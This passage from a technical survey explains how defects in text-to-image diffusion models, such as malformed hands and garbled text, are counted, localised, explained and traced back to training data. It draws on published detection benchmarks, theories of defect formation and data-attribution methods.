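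Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of 100 pictures of the violinist have a malformed hand. The measured defect rate is 12%, but another 100 seeds would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. With $\hat p$ for the measured share, $n$ for the number of pictures and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

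Here the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. With 48 malformed hands in 400 pictures, it would run from about 9% to 16%. The formula also works when no defects turn up. Twenty clean pictures are compatible with a defect rate of up to 16%, and 100 clean pictures with up to 4%.

To test whether the violin causes the defect, the developer needs to compare the 12% defect rate with that of a control prompt that differs only in the suspected cause, as "cat and fish" differs from "cat fighting fish". The control here could be "a person in a red coat holding an umbrella beside a blue door". Using the same 100 seeds for both prompts removes some of the variation that comes from the noise. Suppose that 10 seeds give a malformed hand only with the violin, 2 only with the umbrella, and 2 with both. If the object made no difference, each of the 12 seeds on which the prompts disagree would be equally likely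 to fail with either object, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the violin matters, although the control also gives a malformed hand on 4 of the 100 seeds.

Searching through many prompts can also produce false positives. If 1,000 prompts each had a true defect rate of 5% and were each tested with 100 pictures, about a dozen would exceed SAGE's threshold of 10% by chance. A developer who picks the worst prompts from a long list should therefore count their defects again with new seeds.

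### Defect rates of recent models

Park and colleagues' range of 5% to 36% comes from giving five models 100 captions of everyday photographs. One person inspected the pictures and found structural defects in 36% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 28% from FLUX-schnell, 17% from Qwen-Image, 12% from FLUX-dev and 5% from Google's Nano Banana. If each model made one picture per caption, the interval is again 7% to 20% for FLUX-dev and about 2% to 11% for Nano Banana. The sample is large enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to rank FLUX-dev and Nano Banana reliably.

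Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found higher figures in a much larger count, reported in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*. They had 112 people examine 30,096 pictures from four open models: FLUX.2-dev, Z-Image-Turbo, LongCat-Image and SANA-1.5. Only about 25% of the pictures had no flaws. Another 35.5% had only flaws that are visible without knowing the prompt, 16.3% had only mismatches with the prompt, and 23.1% had both. In total, almost 59% had at least one flaw visible without knowing the prompt.

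Zhang and colleagues also counted odd textures, garbled text and inconsistent lighting, and their annotators checked each picture a second time for anything they had missed. The prompts came from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of requests by users of image generators, which can be stranger than captions of everyday photographs. One asks for a ballerina doing an upside-down star jump on a neon skateboard. Given these differences, the result doesn't mean that open models have become worse since Park and colleagues' count.

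*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) reports expert ratings of several closed models on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT Image 2 received 9.48 for quality and Nano Banana 2.0 received 8.87. These ratings can't be converted into defect rates. The original Qwen-Image received 2.39, even though Park and colleagues found structural defects in only 17% of its pictures, so presumably the raters were responding to much more than malformed hands, or the prompts were harder.

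Park's and Zhang's counts also average over many prompts, so neither gives the defect rate for a single prompt. An average of 12% could mean that every prompt fails about one time in eight, or that about one prompt in eight fails every time. The remedy is another seed in the first case, and another prompt or a change to the model in the second.

### Marking the region

Once a defect recurs, the developer can mark where it appears in the pictures with a defect map, which records a confidence for each pixel. The simplest way to train a network to produce such maps is to minimise the average squared difference between its map $\hat m$ and a map $m$ made by people:

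$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW} \big(\hat m_i - m_i\big)^2 ,$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the picture in pixels. If three out of ten annotators would mark a certain pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected error is 0.3, which is why one can read the values as confidence. They do not measure how bad the defect is. As in the denoiser's own training, small regions count for little: if a malformed hand fills 1% of the picture, a network that outputs zero everywhere has an average error of only 0.01.

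The map can only be as precise as the annotations its network was trained on. Annotators for *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) drew polygons around 18,202 defects in pictures from 13 generators, and three people then scored each polygon as 0 (no defect), 0.5 (ambiguous) or 1 (clear). In other collections, only a point is marked and a circle is drawn around it. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) introduces one such collection, GenBlemish-27K, in which the radius is always a twentieth of the picture's height. A network trained on such circles learns roughly where the defects are but not their outlines.

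Many researchers use boxes, which are quicker to draw. For *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) built the Human Artifact Dataset from 37,554 pictures of people made by SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Annotators drew boxes around poorly drawn faces, torsos, arms, hands, legs and feet. For missing or extra body parts, they boxed the whole person, because a missing arm has no pixels and it is often unclear which of three arms is the extra one. A whole-person box shows who is affected but gives little guidance on what to repaint.

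The researchers trained one detector for poorly drawn parts and another for missing or extra ones, and gave both some photographs of real people with no defects marked, to discourage false alarms. They scored the detectors by AP50, which summarises how many of a detector's boxes are correct and how many defects it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if its overlap with an annotator's box is at least half of the area the two cover together. For example, a box the same size as the annotator's only just passes if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

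The detector for poorly drawn parts scored 74.5 on hands but only 28.9 on arms and 28.1 on legs, which had far fewer examples. The detector for missing and extra parts averaged 23.9, with 42.9 for extra hands and 0 for missing hands, of which the test set contained only two. Both did worse on the better generators, with a score for hands of 80.1 on SDXL and 48.2 on DALL-E 3. Wang, Zhang and Zhang found that some of the most confident false alarms were real defects that the annotators had overlooked, including a distorted face and extra arms in less prominent parts of the picture. Such oversights affect the score more when defects are few and subtle.

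The same study shows that general quality scores detect defects poorly. The researchers used ImageReward and another preference model to rank pictures by how likely they were to contain a defect in a human figure. Both had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Two general vision-language models, GPT-4o and LLaVA, did somewhat better on images from DALL-E 2, but both fell to nearly 0.5 on images from newer generators.

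### Making defects on purpose

Drawing boxes around defects by hand is slow, and people miss some. Park and colleagues avoid both problems by adding defects to real photographs, so they know where each one is. Their system, ArtiAgent, uses a vision-language model to list the objects in a photograph and their parts, such as a person's hands, and a segmentation model to outline them. It then chooses whether to add, remove or distort a part, or to fuse two objects.

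ArtiAgent damages a photograph inside a diffusion transformer. It runs the generation process in reverse to turn the photograph into noise, and stores the value vectors that each patch contributes to attention along the way. When the model turns the noise back into a picture, ArtiAgent gives the target patches the position codes and stored values of other patches. For example, to add a hand, it gives a few background patches the position and content of the existing hand, and the model draws a second one there. ArtiAgent does this only in the early and middle layers and stops before the last denoising steps, because otherwise it could leave visible seams that a detector might learn to look for instead of the defect. Automatic checks then discard changes that are invisible or implausible, and a vision-language model compares the two versions and writes an explanation.

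Such swaps produce a convincing extra hand, so disturbing attention is enough to cause this defect. Extra hands in ordinary generated pictures may have a different cause.

Park and colleagues used ArtiAgent to make 50,000 pairs of clean and damaged pictures and trained two open vision-language models on them. They tested the models on ArtiBench, a set of 1,000 generated pictures, half of them with defects, labelled by 12 people. The table shows three scores, each with a maximum of 1: the share of pictures classified correctly (guessing gives 0.5), the average overlap between the predicted and annotated regions, and how closely the models' explanations resembled those written by people.

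| Model | Detection | Localisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.619 | 0.049 | 0.433 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.582 | 0.095 | 0.420 |
| GPT-5 | 0.599 | 0.061 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.501 | 0.010 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 0.627 | 0.111 | 0.643 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.498 | 0.010 | 0.256 |
| InternVL3.5-8B after training | 0.630 | 0.119 | 0.625 |

Training raised two small models from chance-level performance to slightly above the commercial models of 2025 in detection, and well above them in explanation. The best of them still misclassified 37% of the pictures, and an average overlap of 0.12 is too low to rely on for automatic repair. Part of the improvement in explanation may be stylistic, since the trained models had learned to write short descriptions of defects and the others had not.

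The artificial defects seem to be about as useful for training as real ones. Trained on 1,000 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached a detection accuracy of 0.555 whether the labels came from ArtiAgent or from people. Human labels gave slightly better localisation (0.094 compared with 0.074), which Park and colleagues attribute mainly to ArtiAgent's coarse patches.

### Boxes with reasons

A defect map doesn't show how many defects an image has or what they are. If the violinist's left hand has six fingers and her right hand melts into the bow, the map shows two bright areas that may run together. Zhang and colleagues instead record each defect as a box with a type, a written reason and a severity score from 1 to 100. Annotators drew the boxes and wrote a short reason for each, such as "left hand has six fingers", and the guidelines prohibited vague reasons like "looks wrong". Gemini 3 Pro then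 expanded the reasons and assigned the scores. In a check of 500 boxes using five severity classes, people chose the same class as Gemini 64.8% of the time and were within one class of it 97.2% of the time.

The researchers trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to produce such lists, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had no special training, and with 16 people who annotated the test pictures from scratch. The table covers flaws that don't depend on the prompt. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses defects or raises false alarms. A box had to meet the same overlap requirement as in AP50.

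| Detector | F1 for pictures with a flaw | Share of flawless pictures recognised | F1 for boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.736 | 0.118 | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.733 | 0.076 | 0.200 |
| Trained by imitation | 0.776 | 0.697 | 0.255 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.772 | 0.560 | 0.263 |
| People | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.278 |

The two commercial models score nearly as well as people in the first column, but the second column shows that they found fault with about nine in ten flawless pictures. If the test pictures have the same share of flawed pictures as the whole collection, a detector that flagged every picture would have an F1 of about 0.74. The two models were therefore almost useless for judging whether a picture had a flaw of this kind.

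The human result measures how well two groups of people agree, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. A detector can exceed it by learning the first group's habits, and one version of their detector did exceed it, with an F1 of 0.288 for boxes. This version answered without first writing out its reasoning, which improved the boxes for visible flaws but made those for mismatches worse (0.352 compared with 0.387). This makes sense if people can see a fused finger directly but have to work through the prompt to notice that the ballerina should be upside down.

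### How far people agree, and whether detectors transfer

Annotators may agree on how much of a picture is wrong but disagree about where. This would reconcile an F1 of 0.278 between people with the good agreement reported in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), where annotators painted over defects with a brush. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.82 (interval 0.56 to 0.89), considerably better than when they rated pictures from 1 to 5. But the researchers compared only the share of the picture each annotator had painted, so two people who marked different hands of the same size would count as agreeing perfectly.

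Some of the disagreement over boxes is only about their edges. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.1, agreement between people rose from 0.278 to 0.462. The remaining disagreement presumably comes from defects that one group marked and the other didn't, or from different decisions about whether two bad fingers are one defect or two. A rough box may be good enough for choosing an area to repaint. A researcher who wants to test whether a component of the model affects exactly the defective pixels needs something more precise, and should have several people mark the same pictures.

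Boxes also don't work well for mismatches. On average, a box for a mismatch covered nearly ten times the area of a box for a visible flaw. The ballerina's box enclosed her entire body because her pose was wrong. In such cases, most of the useful information is in the written reason. Heat maps have a different problem, which is that someone has to choose the value above which a pixel counts as defective. Raising this threshold from 0.10 to 0.33 in ImageDoctor, an earlier system that produces such maps, reduced the share of flawed pictures it caught from 94% to 76%.

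A detector trained on one set of generators may not work on newer ones. DiffDoctor's defect detector had an average overlap of 0.175 on LOKI, a benchmark made mostly with older models, but only 0.081 on ArtiBench. Zhang and colleagues tested their own detector on RichHF-18K, an older collection on which ImageDoctor had been trained. Their detector had a lower F1 than ImageDoctor for pictures with visible flaws (0.812 compared with 0.952), but a much higher one for mismatches (0.655 compared with 0.250). When either system reported a visible flaw, it was right at least 96% of the time, which suggests that nearly every picture in the test had one, so the test is a poor measure of false alarms.

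Wang, Zhang and Zhang also tried their detectors on unfamiliar generators, but without human labels to check the results. The detector for poorly drawn parts marked about 9.5 regions per picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.6 from PixArt-Σ and 0.45 from FLUX.1-dev. Better models probably have fewer defects, but the detector may also miss more of the subtle ones, and we can't tell from these counts how much each effect contributes. *ArtifactLens* (2026) tests detection on five existing benchmarks of defects in human figures and reports that no earlier work had used more than one of them.

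Detectors can also learn where defects usually are instead of what they look like. Zhang and colleagues show examples of ImageDoctor marking faces and hands that are normal. Such a detector would mark the violinist's hand in most pictures, and would seem accurate if most of those hands were bad. A developer can check for this by running the detector on pictures with good hands, ideally from the same model and prompt.

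## How a local defect forms during denoising

A detector can mark the violinist's fused fingers in the finished picture, but it can't show how they formed. The denoiser produced her hand over many steps, and the fault may have begun while the hand was still a vague shape, or only when the last details appeared. The timing matters for repair because a system that intervenes too late has too few steps left to redraw the hand. Much of the research on this uses small models, for which one can calculate an ideal denoiser's output and compare it with a trained one's.

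### Pictures assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a perfectly trained denoiser would only copy its training pictures. Given a noisy picture, it would calculate how likely each training picture was to be the source and move the noisy picture towards each in proportion to that likelihood. As the noisy picture came closer to one training picture, that picture's likelihood and influence would grow, until generation ended in an exact copy.

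Real models do produce new pictures, so they must fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks. Such a network computes each pixel's output from a limited neighbourhood (locality), and it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears (equivariance). They derived the best denoiser that is possible under these limits. With locality alone, it moves the pixel at position $x$ in the direction

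$$s_t(u)(x) = \sum_{v} w_v(x)\,\frac{\alpha_t v(x) - u(x)}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad w_v(x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert u_{\Omega_x} - \alpha_t v_{\Omega_x}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\big)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\!\big(-\lVert u_{\Omega_x} - \alpha_t v'_{\Omega_x}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\big)} .$$

Here $u$ is the noisy picture, $v$ runs over the training pictures, $\Omega_x$ is the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of picture and noise. The direction $s_t$, called the score, equals the estimated noise divided by $-\sigma_t$. Each training picture pulls the pixel towards its own value at that position, with a weight $w_v(x)$ equal to the probability that the noisy picture came from $v$, given only the neighbourhood.

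If the neighbourhood is the whole picture, every pixel has the same weights and the formula gives the perfect denoiser, which copies training pictures. With small neighbourhoods, the top left corner can converge on one training picture and the bottom right on another. Adding equivariance lets each neighbourhood match patches from anywhere in the training pictures. The result is a mosaic of patches that fit their immediate surroundings.

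In the simplest example, the training set is one black picture and one white one. A perfect denoiser can produce only those two. A local denoiser with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood, and there are exponentially many of these.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise. They first measured how large an area around each pixel the networks used, which was large in the early steps and small in the late ones, and set the formula's neighbourhoods to match. They fitted nothing else. The formula, which needs no training, predicted individual pictures closely. The headline median $r^2$ (the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for) was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each of four datasets. The detailed results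 are slightly lower for two of the datasets, at 0.90 for small photographs (CIFAR10) and 0.93 for clothing (FashionMNIST).

The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formula also produced matching mistakes from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute these defects to the late denoising steps, when each pixel depends on a neighbourhood less than about 5 pixels wide. Areas further apart than that develop independently within a step, so each can turn into a leg even if the picture already has two.

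Each of the three legs may look fine by itself. A defect map would have to mark one of them, but the cause is that the denoiser drew each leg without information about the others. The location of such a defect is therefore little help in finding its cause. A direct test of this explanation would be to widen the neighbourhoods in the late steps and see whether the extra legs disappear.

The theory assumes a network without attention, the mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture exchange information. Kamb and Ganguli also compared the theory's predictions with pictures from a publicly available U-Net that has attention layers and was trained on CIFAR10. The median $r^2$ over 100 pictures was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the denoiser that copies. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background around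 it. Attention therefore appears to reduce incoherence, though some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the mosaic.

All these pictures were around 30 pixels wide. The networks were small, worked directly on pixels and took no text prompts, so the numbers don't apply to a system like Stable Diffusion.

The source of the locality is also in dispute. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) found that it can come from the training data. They calculated the best linear denoiser, which depends only on how pixel values correlate across the training set. Much like trained networks, it relied on small neighbourhoods for ordinary photographs but on distant pixels for aligned faces. Imperceptible changes to the pixel statistics of the training images changed which pixels the networks relied on. *Sparsely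 Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on this result with a training method that masks part of the data, which weakens some of the correlations and so alters the locality.

*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that neither the data nor locality is a sufficient explanation. In its experiments, which kept the training data the same, changing the number of channels in a network made the pictures less sharp, and treating the picture's edges differently also changed them. If both the data and the architecture affect what a denoiser can coordinate, a developer can't assume that fixing a third leg requires a different architecture.

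### Pictures that fall between two kinds

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. Training data often form separate clusters, or modes, with nothing in between. Hands with four visible fingers might form one cluster and hands with five another. The researchers argue that denoisers sometimes produce pictures from the space between neighbouring clusters, and call these pictures hallucinations.

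They first showed this with single numbers instead of pictures. The training set had 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. The trained model generated 100 million numbers, and a small share fell in the gaps between clusters. This happened less often when the researchers used more training data or more denoising steps, or moved the third cluster from 3 to 4. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a grid, the stray points lay only between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

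The cause in these cases is fairly clearly that the neural network smooths out an abrupt change in direction. A point between two clusters should move toward the nearer one, so the correct direction flips at the midpoint. The network learns a gradual change instead, so a point near the middle gets only a weak push and can remain there. When the researchers replaced the network with the exact score of the three clusters, no points ended up in the gaps.

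Their evidence from pictures is less direct. They trained a model on 64-by-64-pixel pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. Averaging two training pictures would produce faint, overlapping shapes rather than two crisp squares, so Aithal and colleagues suggest that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They base this on a two-dimensional plot of the internal activity, in which pictures with two squares lay between two groups of normal ones. Such plots can distort distances, and the researchers did not repeat the test with an exact score.

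In another experiment, a model was trained on 5,000 photographs of hands from a collection covering 190 people. Each hand was clearly visible against a white background, but the model still drew some hands with missing fingers and some with six to eight. The defect can therefore occur without small or partly hidden hands in the training pictures, which people often blame for it. The experiment doesn't establish that the extra fingers come from interpolation.

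At each step, one can calculate the finished picture that the denoiser's current estimate implies. Aithal and colleagues expected this prediction to be less stable for hallucinations, and they measured its variance over a range of steps:

$$\mathrm{Hal} = \frac{1}{|T_2 - T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2} \big(\hat x_0^{(t)} - \bar x_0\big)^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_0^{(t)}$ is the predicted picture at step $t$ and $\bar x_0$ is its average over the range. With a suitable threshold, this caught 95% of the pictures with repeated shapes while keeping 95% of the good ones. For hands, it caught 80% and kept 81%, in a test of about 130 pictures that the researchers had labelled themselves. A system that discarded the flagged hands would lose about one good picture in five.

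### Letters without spelling

Garbled text usually consists of recognisable letters in an order that makes no sense. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the way denoisers learn. They trained models on simple "languages", in which they could check every picture against a rule.

In one experiment, each training picture showed a row of 8 or 16 brackets, with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right brackets. A U-Net with attention soon drew clear brackets, but half of its rows broke the rule, as expected if it chose each bracket at random. It never did better with 16 brackets. With 8, it eventually memorised many of the training pictures, but a quarter of its output was still wrong.

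In another test, each picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had to add up to the same number as the bottom two. Of the 670 valid combinations, the researchers kept 200 out of the training set. A diffusion transformer eventually followed the rule in about 90% of its pictures and the U-Net in 20.6%, compared with about 7% for four random digits. But fewer than 0.5% of either model's pictures showed a valid combination missing from the training set, so the transformer had mostly memorised combinations without learning to add.

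To see where a network looked, Lu and colleagues defined the Local Dependency Ratio. For a region $R$, such as one digit, it compares how strongly the network's output there depends on the input in $R$ and on the whole input:

$$\mathrm{LDR}(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in R}\left(\partial s_i/\partial u_j\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j}\left(\partial s_i/\partial u_j\right)^2}\right].$$

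A ratio of 1 means the network draws the region without using anything outside it. For the top left digit, the U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio was also high at first, then fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, when its sums began to be correct.

Both models had attention and could have used the whole picture from the start. Lu and colleagues attribute the delay to the weak relations between symbols. In the bracket test, knowing one bracket doesn't help predict any other, and the rule only helps when all the rest are known, so looking further away brings no benefit early in training. They proved that training a simple two-layer network from small initial weights leads towards a state where each output depends only on its own symbol, and that further training won't change that state once the network is in it. The proof covers the bracket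 rule but not the digits, which are not quite independent. For example, two zeros in the top row fit only 1 of the 670 combinations, but would fit between 4 and 5 if the digits were independent.

Results from a third rule support the explanation. When the brackets had to be properly nested, so that nearby ones were strongly related, the U-Net learned to produce valid rows that were not in its training data, and its ratio fell. Models trained on pictures of common English words behaved more like those in the first test, producing plausible non-words such as "profesing" before they memorised the real ones.

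### Abrupt changes partway through

These experiments explain pictures with too many parts or the wrong symbols. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of defect, including blurred patches, unnatural textures and broken structures, but explicitly excluding extra limbs. Its method, ASCED, looks for these defects and tries to correct them during generation.

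Cao and colleagues divide generation into three phases. In the first, profiling, the model sets out a general layout that resembles an average picture. In the second, mutation, local variations appear, some of them odd. In the third, refinement, the model either works these variations into the picture or removes them, and a defect is a variation that survives this phase.

Models can often repair irregularities that someone adds to a picture. For example, if a user paints rough brush strokes on a picture and adds noise, the denoiser can turn the strokes into plausible content. Cao and colleagues found that similar irregularities could persist if they arose during generation. In the affected regions, the score changed rapidly and then suddenly settled, and the regions stopped developing while their surroundings continued to change. The researchers call this a score trap. In their examples,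 using up to 1,000 denoising steps changed the rest of the picture but left the defects almost untouched, so too few steps can't be the cause.

ASCED stores the scores from a range of steps and flags a pixel at position $(i,j)$ if its score changes too abruptly between neighbouring steps:

$$\left|\,\Delta\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\, s_\theta(u_t,t)_{ij}\right)\right| > \tau .$$

The factor $\sigma_t^2/\alpha_t$ compensates for the way scores shrink and grow over time. The threshold $\tau$ is set for each picture as the larger of two values, the typical spread of the changes (their median absolute deviation) and the mean of the stored scores. ASCED combines all the flagged pixels into one region.

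The correction takes place once, at a step $T_c$. Outside the region, ASCED leaves the noisy picture alone. Inside, it replaces it with

$$\gamma\,\xi\,\big(\alpha_{T_c}\hat x_0 + \sigma_{T_c}\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the predicted finished picture, $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ are fresh random noise, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The disturbance is meant to release the region from its trap, and the remaining steps then redraw it to fit its surroundings. ASCED has to wait long enough for defects to appear but leave enough steps for the redrawing. The latest useful moment was when about 48% of the process remained.

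The researchers tested ASCED on models of faces (FFHQ), ImageNet photographs, cats, horses and bedrooms. For detection, they selected 100 pictures with defects and 100 without from each model, so random guessing would be right half the time. PAL is a detector trained on human labels, and LLaVA is a general vision-language model. For LLaVA, they report the result from the best of 50 prompts. For correction, they generated 10,000 pictures per dataset from the same noise and compared the FID, where lower is better.

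| Pictures | Accuracy, ASCED | Accuracy, PAL | Accuracy, LLaVA | FID, uncorrected | FID, ASCED | FID, PAL with ASCED's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56.7% | 51.4% | 63.1% | 36.69 | 36.28 | 36.35 |
| ImageNet | 67.7% | 69.2% | 91.1% | 14.68 | 14.41 | 14.01 |
| Cats | 68.3% | 69.8% | 59.5% | 22.17 | 21.91 | 21.83 |
| Horses | 70.3% | 60.9% | 72.2% | 29.36 | 27.66 | 28.68 |
| Bedrooms | 65.0% | 52.4% | 75.9% | 12.96 | 12.53 | 12.71 |

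ASCED needs no labels and takes about 0.09 seconds per picture, compared with 0.79 for PAL, but it is not accurate. On faces, the 95% interval for 200 pictures runs from about 50% to 63%, so it may be no better than guessing. It tends to miss defects in low-contrast pictures and to flag oddities that the model would have fixed anyway.

FID improved on all five datasets, by 1% to 6%. The pictures also became slightly more varied, which supports the choice of a random disturbance. A simpler correction, which overwrote the region with an earlier prediction, made FID worse on three datasets. But FID describes a whole collection of pictures, and Cao and colleagues did not count how many of the 10,000 pictures had defects before and after, so we don't know how far ASCED lowers the defect rate.

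The ASCED paper argues that disturbing the entire picture would achieve nothing, since it would amount to generating a new picture with the same chance of a defect. If so, the location of the repair matters. A comparison with randomly chosen regions of the same size would show how much ASCED's rather weak detector contributes. The correction leaves the model unchanged, so the next picture is as likely to develop a defect as before.

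### How the explanations fit together

According to each explanation of extra parts and garbled text, the denoiser draws plausible pieces but fails to make them consistent. Existing experiments can't always distinguish these explanations. For example, Kamb and Ganguli's theory might explain the repeated shapes as well as interpolation does, because a network that ignores position could draw a square in the wrong column. Training on more data might distinguish the two explanations. More data reduced interpolation between clusters of numbers, but a denoiser limited to small neighbourhoods should keep drawing third legs however many pictures it is trained on.

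ASCED and the variance measure of Aithal and colleagues also use nearly the same signal. The weighted score in ASCED's rule is the score's contribution to the predicted final image, so both methods look for unusual changes in that prediction. ASCED does this for each pixel, which shows where the change occurs.

Researchers disagree about when the instability occurs. Aithal and colleagues saw it in the last 15 to 20 of 1,000 steps for clusters of numbers, but used steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, for the shapes. Cao and colleagues found that abrupt changes were most common in the middle steps, and Kamb and Ganguli attribute extra limbs to late steps. Different noise schedules and defects may explain part of the disagreement. Using more steps also reduced interpolation but did not remove ASCED's defects. A developer would therefore have to find when the instability occurs for each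 model and type of defect.

### Large text-to-image transformers

Lu and colleagues also applied their ratio to two large transformers, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the prompt "A blackboard with formulas". In FLUX.1-dev, the ratio was 0.93 at the start and stayed close to 0.80 afterwards. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 0.97 to 0.45 near the end, a drop the researchers could not explain. Neither model behaved like the small convolutional networks, which used information from shorter and shorter distances as denoising went on.

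These values are uncertain. To avoid computing every gradient, Lu and colleagues added random noise to the input, either everywhere or only in the region, and took the ratio of the resulting changes in the output. They then multiplied this ratio by the size of the whole input relative to the region. For the Gaussian noise they describe, this correction is unnecessary and would make the results too high. They also tested only one prompt and did not compare garbled text with correct text, so even an accurate high value would not show that local drawing caused the errors.

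In large models, unlike the small ones, the prompt reaches every part of the picture, so it can coordinate regions that would otherwise develop independently. If the prompt includes the exact words on a sign, the denoiser doesn't have to infer each letter from the others, though FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 still made mistakes when Lu and colleagues gave them an exact sentence. A prompt like "a blackboard with formulas" doesn't help in this way, nor does a prompt for a violinist, which will hardly ever specify how many fingers she has.

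## Tracing a defect to the training data

The denoiser learned to draw hands from its training pictures, so a defect such as a violinist's fused fingers may come from particular pictures. Data attribution tries to find them by estimating how much each training picture influenced a given output. If it traced the defect to a few hundred bad pictures, a developer could delete them or correct their captions before training the next version.

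### What counts as influence

Researchers usually define influence by a counterfactual: how would the output change if the developer had left a certain picture out of the training set? Let $\theta$ be the weights of the model trained on everything, and $\theta_{-i}$ the weights after training from scratch without picture $i$. The influence of picture $i$ on a generated picture $\hat x$ is then

$$I_i = \mathcal{L}(\hat x;\theta_{-i}) - \mathcal{L}(\hat x;\theta),$$

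where $\mathcal{L}$ is the denoising error from the training objective, calculated on the generated picture. If the error rises when picture $i$ is missing, that picture helped the model produce $\hat x$. If the error falls, the picture was steering the model away from $\hat x$, and its influence is negative.

Measuring each training picture's exact influence on a defect would take one full training run per picture. A single picture also rarely matters much, so most tests remove hundreds at once. A group's influence is not always the sum of its members' influences. For example, if a collection contains two copies of a stamped photograph, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both may stop the model from reproducing the stamp.

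Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) found in *The Journey, Not the Destination* that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to generate similar images from the same noise. This makes it possible to compare a model with one retrained without certain training images. If the two generate quite different images from the same noise, the removed images probably influenced the original result.

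Searching for training pictures that resemble the output is simpler, but it can miss the ones that caused the defect. Suppose the picture of the violinist has an agency's stamp in the corner. The most similar training pictures will show violinists and red coats, and many will have no stamp. The model may have learned to draw the stamp from pictures of football matches and skylines. Conversely, a photograph that looks almost identical to the output may have had no influence of its own if the model learned the same thing from a thousand others.

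A training picture can resemble the output and still have a negative influence on it. Georgiev and colleagues followed a small model as it drew a horse. Once the denoiser had determined that the output would be a horse, the pictures with the most negative influence also showed horses. They argue that nothing could then steer the model away from drawing a horse, so training pictures could influence only features that were still undecided, such as the horse's colour.

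### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows which training pictures influenced a given Stable Diffusion output, so there are no known answers for testing attribution methods. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created some by fine-tuning a copy of Stable Diffusion on new pictures, either a single photograph, such as one of a particular cat, or a small set in one style. When they prompted the copy for that cat, the photograph must have influenced the output. They repeated this more than 18,000 times and generated over 4 million pictures.

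A good attribution method should rank the added photograph above random pictures from the original training data. The researchers used this test to compare measures of visual similarity. They then used it to improve the measures by training them to place each generated picture close to the added photograph that influenced it.

They describe their answer key as noisy, since every output also depends on the model's earlier training. The added photograph is also among the last things the model learns from, and it has its own made-up word in the prompt. A photograph that was one of billions in the earlier training data probably leaves a much fainter trace, so a method that finds the added photograph may still miss an ordinary one.

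### Comparing gradients

Methods that work on ordinary training pictures have to estimate the effect of leaving a picture out without retraining the model. TRAK, a method originally made for classifiers, does this with gradients. The gradient for a picture is the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the error on that picture. TRAK compresses each gradient into a shorter vector $\phi$ and calculates

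$$\tau_i = \phi(\hat x)^{\top}\big(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi(x_i),$$

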